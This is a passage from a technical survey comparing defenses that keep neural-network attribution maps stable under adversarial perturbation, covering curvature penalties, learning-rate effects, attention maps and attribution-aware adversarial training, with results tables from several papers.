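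The penalty requires softplus or another smooth activation, since the Hessian of a ReLU network's class score is zero almost everywhere.

### What the three remedies achieved on CIFAR-10

Dombrowski and colleagues trained the same small convolutional network many times with different settings. They then added Gaussian noise to all 10,000 test images and measured the Pearson correlation between the gradient maps before and after. These are results for their strongest noise, with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range:

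| Training | Test accuracy | Correlation of maps |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no weight decay | 85.8% | 0.32 |
| ReLU, moderate weight decay | 88.6% | 0.45 |
| ReLU, ten times as much weight decay | 86.1% | 0.62 |
| Moderate weight decay, softplus β = 10 | 88.8% | 0.49 |
| Moderate weight decay, softplus β = 1 | 86.8% | 0.63 |
| Moderate weight decay, softplus β = 10, light Hessian penalty | 88.2% | 0.73 |
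| The same with a penalty 100 times stronger | 86.5% | 0.88 |

The Hessian penalty gives the best trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Among the networks with 86% to 87% accuracy, it reaches a correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.62 for weight decay alone and 0.63 for a low β. It also works differently from the other two methods, since it shrinks the Hessian much more than the weights.

The main comparison, 0.32 against 0.73, slightly overstates the defense's benefit because the network that scored 0.32 had no weight decay, which most practitioners would use anyway to improve accuracy. Compared with a network trained with moderate weight decay, the defense raises the score from 0.45 to 0.73 and lowers accuracy by less than half a point.

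The light penalty also raised the correlation for other attribution methods, from 0.53 to 0.82 for Integrated Gradients and from 0.91 to 0.98 for LRP, which was already stable.

All of these tests use random noise. Dombrowski and colleagues tried Laplace noise as well as Gaussian noise, with similar results. They also tried salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a few pixels black or white, but softplus and the Hessian penalty helped less against it. The 2020 paper reports no optimised attack, in which someone searches for the most damaging change.

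A deliberate change to an image could alter the gradient far more than random noise of the same length. If all the curvature at a CIFAR-10 image lay in one of its 3,072 directions, random noise would mostly miss that direction and change the gradient by only about 1/55 (one over the square root of 3,072) as much as a deliberate change. Lowering the Frobenius norm of the Hessian should still help against an attacker, because the norm limits the curvature in every direction, but the correlations in the table don't measure how much it helps.

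### Penalising the most curved direction

Smooth Surface Regularization (SSR), a method by Wang and colleagues, penalizes curvature in the most curved direction by adding the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian to the training loss.

SSR works with ReLU networks because it uses the Hessian of the training loss instead of that of the class score. The scores are piecewise linear, but the step that turns them into probabilities is curved. This gives a closed formula, which Wang and colleagues took from earlier work by Singla and colleagues:

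$$\tilde H=W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)W^\top$$

The columns of $W$ are the gradients of the class scores, and $p$ is the list of class probabilities. For CIFAR-10, $\tilde H$ is a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix, but its largest eigenvalue equals that of a 10 by 10 matrix with one row and column per class.

A network can reduce the SSR penalty by becoming more confident, even if its score gradients stay the same. With two classes, the largest eigenvalue is $p_1p_2$ times the squared distance between the two score gradients. If the probabilities move from 50/50 to 99/1 and the gradients do not change, the eigenvalue falls from 0.25 to about 0.01 times that squared distance. The penalty also does not account for the jumps in the gradient at the ReLU kinks. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether SSR stabilises the maps.

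Wang and colleagues tested it with optimised attacks on 500 CIFAR-10 images and a small residual network, ResNet-20. They summarised the results over four attack sizes, on the same scales as in their smoothing experiments: a map that never moved would score 3, 3 and 0. These are the results for gradient maps under the targeted attack:

| Training | Top-20 intersection | Rank correlation | Cosine distance | Hours per epoch | Training accuracy |
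|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.49 | 1.82 | 0.72 | not given | not given |
| SSR | 0.80 | 2.24 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 81.2% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 1.04 | 2.15 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 82.9% |
| IG-NORM | 2.56 | 2.91 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 49.5% |

SSR clearly improves on standard training, but an intersection of 0.80 out of 3 means the attacker still replaced most of the top 20 pixels. IG-NORM, the attribution-specific training method of Chen and colleagues, produced far more stable maps, but the network it trained misclassified half of its training images.

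SSR's rough tie with adversarial training is weak evidence of how the two methods compare, because the adversarial training used only tiny perturbations. It allowed a total change of 0.25 per image, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 255. Wang and colleagues noticed that adversarial training did much better when they rescaled the pixels to run from 0 to 1, which makes the same 0.25 a far larger change.

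The accuracies in the table are for training images, so the loss of accuracy on new images is unknown. When Wang and colleagues raised the penalty from 0.3 to 0.9, training accuracy after 25 epochs fell from 81% to 62%, and some of the stability measures did not improve.

### Lower curvature from a larger learning rate

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, by Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, proposes training with a large learning rate to get low curvature without any penalty. The learning rate η sets the size of the steps that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training algorithm, takes when it updates the weights.

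A single weight $w$ with the loss $\tfrac{a}{2}w^2$ illustrates the effect. Each step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta a$, so training converges only if the curvature $a$ is below $2/\eta$. This limit is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01 and 20 for a learning rate of 0.1. Large learning rates therefore steer training towards flat regions, and the effect is strongest just below the rate at which training breaks down, known as the edge of stability.

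This concerns curvature with respect to the weights, whereas attributions depend on curvature with respect to the input. The two are related because a network multiplies its inputs by its weights. If the output reacts strongly to a small change in the input, it usually also reacts strongly to a small change in the first layer's weights. Earlier work had turned this into an inequality, and combining it with the limit on weight curvature gives

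$$\mathbb E\big[\lambda_{\max}(G_x)\big]\le\frac{\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{tr}(G_\theta)\big]}{c(x)}\le\frac{2}{\eta\,c(x)},\qquad c(x)=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{\|h_{l-1}(x)\|^2}{\|\theta_l\|^2\,\|\nabla_xh_{l-1}(x)\|^2}$$

The matrices $G_x$ and $G_\theta$ approximate the Hessians with respect to the input and the weights. $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue, and the trace (tr) is the sum of all eigenvalues. In the formula for $c(x)$, $h_{l-1}$ is the signal entering layer $l$ and $\theta_l$ is that layer's weights.

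Mehrpanah and colleagues conclude that, of two networks trained by SGD with different constant learning rates, the one with the higher rate has the lower expected input curvature. Their proposition rests on three assumptions:

- Training has nearly converged and is stable.
- The loss is twice continuously differentiable in both the weights and the inputs.
- $c(x)$ does not fall as the learning rate rises.

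The assumption that $c(x)$ rises with the learning rate held in a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits. Curvature in that network fell long before training converged, so the effect may not depend on convergence.

The proof doesn't fully support the proposition. The inequality implies only that a higher learning rate lowers an upper bound on the curvature, and the curvature of a network trained at a low rate may be far below its own, higher bound. Mehrpanah and colleagues add that the gap between the actual curvature and the bound shrinks as the learning rate grows. This works against their conclusion, because it means the high-rate network's curvature is closer to its bound. The case for large learning rates therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

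These experiments used Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, from scratch. For each of 500 images, they then searched for the small change that rotated the gradient map the most while keeping the class probabilities nearly the same. They measured sensitivity as $2\sin(\alpha/2)$, where α is the angle between the original and changed maps. A value of 0 means no change, and 2 means that the map reversed.

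| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Smooth activations | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Explicit penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

Training ResNet-50 with a learning rate of 0.5 instead of 0.005 reduced the typical turn of the map from about 36 degrees to 6, and accuracy rose. The explicit penalty did about as well, but training took around four times as long. Mehrpanah and colleagues call this penalty explicit curvature regularization, although it penalises the size of the input gradient. The experiment therefore doesn't compare large learning rates with Dombrowski and colleagues' Hessian penalty or with SSR.

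The smooth-activation row provides some of the evidence missing from the 2020 paper, since training ResNet-50 with softplus also protected the maps from an optimised attack. Replacing ReLU with softplus (β = 1) after training worked much less well, with accuracy falling to 10%, the level of random guessing. A defender could keep the original network for predictions and use the softplus copy only to compute maps, but the maps would then explain a network that can no longer tell the classes apart.

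The benefit may be smaller in practice. Mehrpanah and colleagues chose a low baseline rate so that every competing method would train without breaking down. Many practitioners already use larger rates to improve accuracy, so they may already have much of the benefit. The attack also took only ten steps, compared with 50 in Wang and colleagues' tests, and a longer attack might move the maps further.

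The transformer result is also weaker than it looks, because the baseline in the table uses ReLU, while vision transformers normally use GELU, a smooth activation. The GELU version, in the smooth-activation row, had a sensitivity of 0.07 even at the low learning rate, the same as the ReLU version at the high one. For a standard transformer, the table thus shows that the larger rate improves accuracy but not stability. The larger rate also made the final classification layer unstable, so that layer had to learn at a tenth of the rate of the others.

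On CIFAR-10, with the smaller ResNet-18, a large learning rate reduced sensitivity from 0.35 to 0.24, and training with softplus reduced it to 0.08. The explicit penalty made the maps less stable, increasing sensitivity to 0.57.

### Why attention maps do not benefit

Vision transformers divide an image into patches, and each attention layer assigns weights that determine how much each patch draws on the others. Many users read these weights directly as another kind of attribution, a map of each patch's importance. This map is not a gradient, so low input curvature does not by itself keep it stable.

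According to Mehrpanah and colleagues, how far an attacker can move the attention map depends on how concentrated the weights can become. The softmax function in each attention layer makes the weights positive, with a sum of 1. If a layer with four patches can put all its weight on one patch, an attacker may be able to move the map from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0, 0), a distance of 1.41. If no patch can receive more than 0.4, a comparable move, from (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2), covers a distance of only 0.28.

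Entropy measures how evenly the attention weights are spread. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that the largest possible change in the attention map shrinks as the layer's minimum attainable entropy rises. A large learning rate enlarges the matrices that produce the weights, which lets the entropy fall. It can therefore make attention maps less stable, even though it steadies gradient maps. The proof covers every map that the layer could produce, including maps that no small change to the image would reach, so an attacker may be unable to achieve the largest possible change.

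A test of the explanation replaced softmax with a version of attention whose weights need not sum to 1. The table shows the sensitivity of five attention-based maps for ViT-B/16 on Imagenette. Rollout and flow are two ways of tracing attention through successive layers.

| Map | Softmax, low rate | Softmax, large rate | No normalisation, low rate | No normalisation, large rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
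| Final layer | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Average over layers | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Flow | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Attention combined with gradients | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 1.01 |

With softmax, the large learning rate made three of the five maps two to four times as sensitive and improved none. Without normalisation, it improved three of the five. This supports the explanation but does not provide a usable defense, because four of the five maps were still more sensitive than those of the ordinary softmax network at the low rate. The improvement also appeared only with GELU, which Mehrpanah and colleagues do not explain. In addition, a changed attention layer cannot reuse pretrained weights.

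Raising the softmax temperature would also make the maps more stable, because it spreads the weights more evenly. If the temperature is too high, however, every patch gets the same weight and the map carries no information.

The results for CIFAR-10 fit the theory less well. In a small transformer with ordinary softmax attention, the large learning rate made three of the five maps more stable. The sensitivity of the final layer's map fell from 0.91 to 0.00. The average entropy was almost exactly at its maximum under both learning rates, so differences in entropy can hardly explain the change.

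## Training networks to keep their attributions stable under attack

Low curvature protects attributions only indirectly. In attribution-specific adversarial training, the defender attacks the network at each step by searching for the small input change that alters the attribution most, then adjusts the weights so that this change has less effect.

### One optimisation inside another

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020), in *FAR*, write the problem in a general form that covers most of the published methods:

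$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{(x,y)}\Big\{\ell(x,y;\theta)+\lambda\max_{\|\tilde x-x\|\le\varepsilon} d\big(A(\tilde x),A(x)\big)\Big\}$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary classification loss, $A$ is the attribution, $d$ is any smooth measure of how much two attributions differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For each batch, training first holds the weights $\theta$ fixed and searches for the worst altered input $\tilde x$ within distance ε (the inner maximisation), then holds $\tilde x$ fixed and updates $\theta$ (the outer minimisation).

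One variant moves the classification loss inside the maximum and applies it to the altered input. This trains the network to keep both its predictions and its attributions stable under attack.

Most attributions are computed from gradients, so both the search and the weight update need second derivatives. As with the Hessian penalty, defenders usually replace ReLU with softplus here. Training also takes a lot of computation. If the attribution averages gradients at ten points and the search takes seven steps, each image needs 70 gradient evaluations, each differentiated again, before each weight update.

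### Penalising the attribution of the attack's effect

Robust Attribution Regularization (RAR), the method of Chen and colleagues, uses Integrated Gradients in an unusual way. The baseline is the clean image instead of a black one, and the function to be explained is the training loss instead of the class score. The resulting scores divide the change in the loss among the pixels that the attacker altered. The version called IG-NORM penalises the sum of their absolute values:

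$$\ell(x,y;\theta)+\lambda\max_{\tilde x}\big\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell_y}(x,\tilde x)\big\|_1$$

Suppose an attack changes two pixels, one raising the loss by 3 and the other lowering it by 3. By completeness, the attribution scores sum to the total change in the loss, which is zero. Ordinary adversarial training uses only that total, so it would not penalise the change. IG-NORM penalises the sum of the absolute values, which is 6. A variant, IG-SUM-NORM, adds the same penalty to the loss on the attacked image and maximises the sum.

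RAR penalizes a loss that responds strongly to the input, as well as movement in the attribution map. A linear classifier's gradient map never changes, but its penalty is still positive because altering a pixel alters the loss. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a one-layer network, the RAR objective is the same as ordinary adversarial training.

They tested four image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and flowers. The table compares standard training with IG-SUM-NORM, using k = 1,000 for the flowers and 100 for the rest:

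| Dataset | Accuracy | Top-k intersection | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% → 98.3% | 47% → 72% | 0.18 → 0.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.9% → 85.4% | 39% → 72% | 0.46 → 0.67 |
| GTSRB | 98.6% → 95.7% | 54% → 74% | 0.68 → 0.77 |
| Flower | 86.8% → 82.4% | 8% → 66% | 0.50 → 0.80 |

Chen and colleagues call the loss of accuracy very small, which is fair for the digits but less so for the clothing, where the error rate rose from 9% to 15%. They also report that when IG-NORM training stopped on MNIST, the classification loss was about 1 but the attribution penalty was still between 10 and 20, so the optimisation had not worked well. They suspect that the second derivatives were to blame, since these made training unstable in deeper networks. The same problem may explain why the IG-NORM network that Wang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 misclassified half of its training images.

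### Making the gradient resemble the image

Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, start from the observation that two nearly identical images must have similar maps if each map closely resembles its image. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of the correct class's score. The triangle inequality gives

$$\max_\delta\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|\le 2\max_\delta\|g(x+\delta)-(x+\delta)\|+\varepsilon$$

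If the gradient map always stays within 0.2 of its image and the attacker can move the image by at most 0.1, the map can move by at most 0.5.

Their method, ART, measures resemblance by the cosine. It also compares the gradient for the correct class with the gradient $g^{*}$ for the highest-scoring wrong class:

$$L_{\text{attr}}=\log\Big(1+e^{-[\cos(g,x)-\cos(g^{*},x)]}\Big)$$

If both gradients resemble the image equally, the loss is 0.69. If the gradient's cosine similarity to the image is 0.6 for the correct class and 0.1 for the wrong one, the loss falls to 0.47. The inner step searches for the altered image that maximizes this loss, and the network then trains on that image with both losses. Using more than three search steps brought no improvement.

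The bound motivates the method but guarantees little. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, so two maps that each come this close to nearly the same image can still point 52 degrees apart. The case for ART rests on its results, which Singh and colleagues measured on Integrated Gradients maps of 1,000 test images per dataset:

| Dataset | Accuracy | Top-k intersection | Kendall's τ |
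|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.3% → 89.8% | 40% → 93% | 0.49 → 0.92 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.7% → 95.5% | 60% → 61% | 0.57 → 0.73 |
| GTSRB | 99.4% → 98.5% | 69% → 92% | 0.76 → 0.89 |
| Flower | 93.9% → 93.2% | 38% → 80% | 0.56 → 0.85 |

ART lowered accuracy by at most one point on every dataset except CIFAR-10. Its weakest result was on house numbers, where top-k intersection hardly improved. On CIFAR-10, top-k intersection also rose from 14% to 76% for plain gradients, which ART's loss acts on directly. For GradSHAP, a gradient-based estimate of Shapley values, it rose from 5% to 48%. A targeted attack lowered the intersection for Integrated Gradients to 71%.

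Singh and colleagues' test on photographs of birds suggests that training a gradient to resemble the image does not make it copy the whole picture, background included. They drew a box around the brightest part of each gradient map and counted how often it overlapped sufficiently with a hand-drawn box around the bird. For a ResNet-50, this happened in 50% of cases with standard training and 83% with ART, while classification accuracy fell from 81% to 78%.

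Ivankay and colleagues object that ART depends on arbitrary features of the data. A black pixel has the value 0 and contributes nothing to the product of image and gradient, so the loss does not directly constrain the gradient there. Most of an MNIST image is black, and in their tests ART reached a top-k intersection of only 0.52, compared with 0.43 for standard training. Rescaling the pixels to run from −1 to 1 raised it only to 0.58, and also made the loss reward negative gradients at black pixels. For a table with categories such as occupation, it is unclear what resemblance between a gradient and its input would mean.

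### Comparing the two maps directly

Ivankay and colleagues' own methods avoid this problem by comparing the altered image's map with the clean image's map. They compute the maps using Integrated Gradients with a black baseline and turn the Pearson correlation $r$ between them into a penalty of $1-(r+1)/2$. The penalty ranges from 0 for identical maps to 1 for exactly opposite ones. In the five-feature credit example, where the attack left a Pearson correlation of 0.18, it would be 0.41. Pearson correlation is a differentiable substitute for top-k intersection and Kendall's τ.

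AAT adds this penalty to the ordinary loss on clean images. AdvAAT also trains the predictions to withstand attack.

| Dataset | Accuracy: standard | AAT | AdvAAT | Top-k: standard | AAT | AdvAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.4% | 98.4% | 98.7% | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.5% | 89.8% | 86.7% | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.9% | 73.7% | 72.2% | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
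| GTSRB | 98.5% | 95.6% | 91.7% | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 89.1% | 88.4% | 80.2% | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Either method raised Kendall's τ from between −0.02 and 0.20 to between 0.70 and 0.82. AAT lowered accuracy by less than a point on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, but by 16 points on CIFAR-10.

Networks trained with AAT show that stable attribution maps do not guarantee stable predictions. An attack on the predictions reduced their accuracy to nearly zero on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and Restricted ImageNet. With AdvAAT, accuracy under attack was 77%, 41% and 61%, respectively.

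Wang and Kong use cosine similarity for the same purpose, penalising $1-\cos(\mathrm{IG}(x),\mathrm{IG}(\tilde x))$. They avoid Pearson correlation because it is unstable when the scores in a map vary little. Their method can also reuse the altered images that ordinary adversarial training generates, so it doesn't need a separate search. However, those images are chosen to do the most damage to the prediction, and may not be the ones that change the attribution most.

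The figures from different teams are not directly comparable. Chen and colleagues measured a top-k intersection of 54% for Integrated Gradients under standard training, while Singh and colleagues measured 69% and Ivankay and colleagues 39% on the same traffic signs. Their networks and attack settings differed, and even the random starting weights can affect the result. When Ivankay and colleagues trained the same MNIST network from seven kinds of starting weights, accuracy barely changed, but the top-k intersection of the plain gradient maps ranged from 0.09 to 0.27. With AAT the range was narrower, from 0.30 to 0.39, but still far below the 0.76 for the Integrated Gradients maps that the AAT loss protects.

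### Widening the gaps between scores

A user who reads only the top few features does not mind if the scores move, provided the order survives. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, therefore train the network to separate the important features from the rest. Consider two credit models, each with three features, and an attack that takes 0.05 from the score for income and adds 0.05 to the score for missed payments:

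| Feature | Model A: before | Model A: after | Model B: before | Model B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Missed payments | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Debt | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Both attributions move by the same distance. The top feature changes in model A because the gap between the top two scores was only 0.04. In model B the gap was 0.30, so income would stay on top unless each score moved 0.15 towards the other.

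Their method, R2ET, combines this idea with a curvature penalty. With $s_i$ as the score of the feature ranked $i$-th on the clean input, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{class}}-\lambda_1\sum_{i\le k}\ \sum_{j>k}(s_i-s_j)+\lambda_2\|H\|$$

The middle term rewards every gap between a top-k feature and one outside the top k. The last term penalises the Hessian $H$, which determines how quickly an attacker can close those gaps. Chen, Guo and colleagues derive both terms from a lower limit on the average gap between the clean and the altered input:

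$$\text{average gap}\ \ge\ s_i-s_j-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\|H_i-H_j\|$$

$H_i$ and $H_j$ are the rows of the Hessian for the two features. If ε is 0.1 and the norm is 2, the limit is 0.20 for model B and −0.06 for model A. The formula uses only the Hessian at the clean input, so strictly it requires the curvature to stay about the same throughout the neighbourhood.

R2ET has no inner search, so it needs much less computation than nested training. However, a network can widen its gaps by multiplying all its gradients by the same factor, which does not make the ranking more stable because the attacker's effect grows by the same factor. Dividing the gap by the curvature would remove this shortcut, but when Chen, Guo and colleagues tried such a ratio, training hardly converged.

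The experiments measured the top-k intersection of gradient maps under an attack on the ranking. They used k = 8 for the three tabular datasets (Adult, Bank and COMPAS) and k = 50 for the rest, including the graph datasets ADHD and BP.

| Dataset | Standard | Curvature penalty only | Gap term only | R2ET (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 87.6% | 87.1% | 97.5% | 92.1% |
| Bank | 83.0% | 78.4% | 100.0% | 80.4% |
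| COMPAS | 84.2% | 82.6% | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| MNIST | 59.0% | 85.2% | 82.8% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.5% | 77.1% | 67.3% | 75.0% |
| ADHD | 45.5% | 58.2% | 60.7% | 71.6% |
| BP | 69.4% | 75.0% | 70.9% | 71.5% |

The gap term alone beat standard training on every dataset. Its contribution is clearest on the three tabular datasets, where the curvature penalty did slightly worse than no defense. On CIFAR-10, the curvature penalty accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The full method was not consistently the best combination, and on Bank it was worse than standard training. Training with softplus alone gave 97.4%, 95.4% and 99.5% on the tabular datasets, so it is a good first defense to try on tabular data.

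Chen, Guo and colleagues aimed to compare networks that predicted about equally well. They note that the curvature-only network for BP was an exception, with an AUC about 4 to 5% lower than its R2ET counterpart's. AUC is a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two classes.

The experiments also expose a weakness in how researchers test such defenses. A network can look fairly robust if the only attack tried is one that maximises the distance between the two maps. That attack left the undefended ADHD network with an intersection of 81%, compared with 45.5% for the attack on the ranking.

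### Sampling neighbours instead of searching for the worst one

ATEX, which Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) propose in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, replaces the worst-case search with random sampling and never compares two attributions. It trains a new network $g$ to imitate an existing one, $f$, with the loss

$$L\big(g(x),f(x)\big)+\alpha\sum_{x^i}\sum_{x^p}L\big(g(x^p),f(x^i)\big)$$

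Each $x^i$ lies a short distance from $x$ along the direction of $f$'s SmoothGrad map, and each $x^p$ lies a short distance from $x^i$ at right angles to that direction. The new network's output at $x^p$ must match the old network's output at $x^i$, so a step at right angles must not change the output.

For an input (2, 3) whose attribution points entirely along the first feature, one sample might be $x^i$ = (2.1, 3), with $x^p$ = (2.1, 3.1). The network learns to keep its output the same when the second feature rises from 3 to 3.1. If this holds for all such steps, its gradient near the input can only point along the first feature. The gradient's length may still change, which Tang and colleagues accept because the relative importance of the features stays the same.

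The loss contains only predictions, so the weight update needs no second derivatives. A batch took 1.2 seconds, compared with 6.1 seconds for a version that penalised changes in the gradient map directly, also at sampled neighbours. The table shows results for their largest untargeted attack, which could change each input by up to 0.08 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1:

| Dataset and measure | Softplus network | Direct penalty | ATEX |
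|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, rank correlation | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Fashion-MNIST, top-k intersection | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| MNIST, rank correlation | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| MNIST, top-k intersection | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

The ATEX network's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was 87.0%, compared with 88.4% when Tang and colleagues trained it for a smaller attack of 0.02. Its accuracy on MNIST stayed at about 99%. Against the smallest targeted attack on MNIST, ATEX had a slightly lower top-k intersection than the softplus network (0.70 versus 0.73).

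Tang and colleagues set ATEX's sampling distance equal to the size of the attack, which a defender would not know in advance. An image of 784 pixels also has 783 independent sideways directions, so a few random samples will mostly miss the one an attacker would choose. The comparison does not show how ATEX would perform against the nested methods, because neither of the other methods in the table trains on worst-case inputs.

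### Guiding the map towards meaningful regions

*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* adds a reference map $M(x)$ that indicates where the attribution ought to lie. The method, EGAT, uses Grad-CAM maps and combines four losses:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\lambda_1\big[\mathrm{KL}(f(x)\,\|\,f(\tilde x))+\lambda_4\|A(x)-A(\tilde x)\|_2\big]+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(A(x),M(x)\big)+\lambda_3\mathcal L_{\text{reg}}$$

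The bracketed terms penalise changes in the predicted probabilities (KL) and in the map. As in Wang and Kong's method, the altered image $\tilde x$ is the one that most damages the prediction. The BCE term compares the map with the reference pixel by pixel and penalises differences. The last term trains the network on blends of two images from the same class and favours small maps.

Ideally, people would mark the relevant region of every training image, but this is expensive, so EGAT by default uses a grayscale copy of the image as the reference. The theory is that contrast and brightness often follow the outlines of objects. This is a crude guide because the background can be brighter than the object, as when a black dog stands in front of a white wall.

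In tests of a ResNet-50 on eight sets of photographs, accuracy under attack rose from between 4% and 39% with standard training to between 42% and 98%. Accuracy on clean images changed by between −1.1 and +2.6 points, and training took about 16% longer. But the experiments included no measurements of top-k intersection or rank correlation, and the only evidence that the attribution maps stayed stable is a visual comparison of three images.

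The grayscale guide itself brought little consistent benefit. Without it, accuracy under attack was about the same or higher on most of the eight sets. One test of the maps deleted the highlighted region and measured how far the predicted probability fell. The guide improved this result on four sets and worsened it on the other four. When the network was given only the highlighted region, the guide made its predictions worse on six of the eight sets.

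Human-marked regions worked better, raising accuracy from 46.6% to 56.8% on photographs from VOC2007, a dataset the network had not trained on. Annotation may therefore be worth the effort, although this experiment measured accuracy and not the stability of the attribution maps.

### The constant-attribution loophole

A model can minimize a loss that rewards only stability by giving every input the same attribution. If every applicant receives the attribution scores (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), for example, no attack can change them. The distance between any two maps is then 0, their correlation is 1 and their top-k intersection is 100%. A linear model has the same gradient map for every input, and a model with a constant output has a gradient map of zero everywhere.

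The classification loss rules out a network with a constant output, because such a network cannot distinguish between classes. It still allows a network whose output is almost flat around each training image and changes only between images. It also does not determine which of several equally accurate networks training will find. Increasing λ gives the stability term more weight, and Singh and colleagues found that this lowered test accuracy, even though ART's loss does not reward a constant map.

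The methods differ in what else ties the map to the input:

- **RAR** penalises a constant nonzero gradient, as the linear example shows, but not a loss that is flat around each image.
- **AAT and AdvAAT** take the network's own clean map as the target, so a fixed pattern shared by all images would satisfy the penalty. Completeness only requires the scores to add up to the right total. The general FAR objective also accepts target maps from outside, which would close the loophole wherever somebody can supply them.
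- **R2ET** excludes a map with equal scores everywhere, because its gaps would be zero. It would accept the same ranking for every input.
- **ART** closes the loophole, since one fixed map cannot resemble every image, and the wrong class's gradient must resemble the image less than the correct one's.
- **ATEX** ties the new network to the predictions and attributions of the old one, which vary between inputs. Any error in the old attributions carries over.
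- **EGAT** needs its reference map for this purpose. The term that favours small maps would otherwise make an empty one attractive.

Closing the loophole therefore always requires a further assumption about what a good map looks like: that it resembles the image, matches an earlier network's map, or covers a region someone has marked. If that assumption is wrong for a particular image, training will stabilise the wrong map.

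## How ordinary adversarial training compares with attribution-specific training

Ordinary adversarial training is designed to protect only a network's predictions. It takes less computation than attribution-specific training and needs no assumption about what a good attribution map looks like, so if it also keeps attributions stable, a defender has little reason to use anything more elaborate. Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does so for Grad-CAM in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*. Ordinary adversarial training protected the maps against every attack they tried, while five of the six defenses designed for attributions failed against at least one.

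### The defenses and the attacks

Hahnemann and colleagues started with three copies of ResNet20, a small convolutional network, which classified about 92% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They then trained the copies further with nine defenses. Three of these were ordinary adversarial training methods: PGD-AT, TRADES and MART. PGD-AT trains the network to classify altered images correctly. TRADES trains it on the clean image $x$ and penalises any change in the predicted probabilities $f$ when an attack turns $x$ into $\tilde x$:

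$$\mathcal L_{\text{TRADES}}=\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(\tilde x)\big)$$

MART classifies the altered image, like PGD-AT, and adds a penalty like that of TRADES, with more weight on images the network finds difficult.

For each ordinary method, they built an attribution-specific version whose name starts with X. X-TRADES, for example, adds two terms to the TRADES loss:

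$$\lambda_1\,d\big(h(x),h_0(x)\big)+\lambda_2\,d\big(h(x),h(\tilde x)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the network's Grad-CAM map, $h_0$ is the map from the original network, and $d$ is the mean squared difference. The second term keeps the map stable under attack. The first keeps clean maps close to the original ones, so the network can't achieve stability by giving every input the same map. X-PGD-AT amounts to the FAR objective applied to Grad-CAM. The remaining defenses were ATEX, a version of RAR rewritten for Grad-CAM, and CRC, which keeps maps similar under random changes to the input.

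The attacks had five goals. In four of them, the attacker either preserved or changed the prediction while pushing the map either towards a chosen target or as far as possible from the original. In the fifth, the attacker changed the prediction but kept the map as it was, so that checking the map would not reveal the attack. The target map was a square, and each pixel value could change by up to 8 levels out of 255. The attacker had full access to the defended network, and Hahnemann and colleagues searched for the best attack settings separately for each network.

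Each test attack ran for 500 steps because attacks on the map had been found to converge much more slowly than attacks on the prediction. Accuracy under attack levelled off early, but the map kept moving closer to the target for at least 200 steps. Some earlier tests of defenses used 50 steps or fewer, which may well have made some defenses look better than they are. However, 200 steps is not a universal minimum, since the number needed also depends on the step size and the attribution method.

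Hahnemann and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the mean squared difference between the resulting map and the target square was below 0.084. Seven people had judged whether sample maps were close to the square, and this cut-off best matched the majority verdict on each map. The fooling rate is the share of attacked images for which the attack succeeds.

### Which defenses kept the map in place

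The table shows the results when the attacker preserved the prediction and tried to impose the square. The last column gives the mean squared difference between a network's maps before and after the attack.

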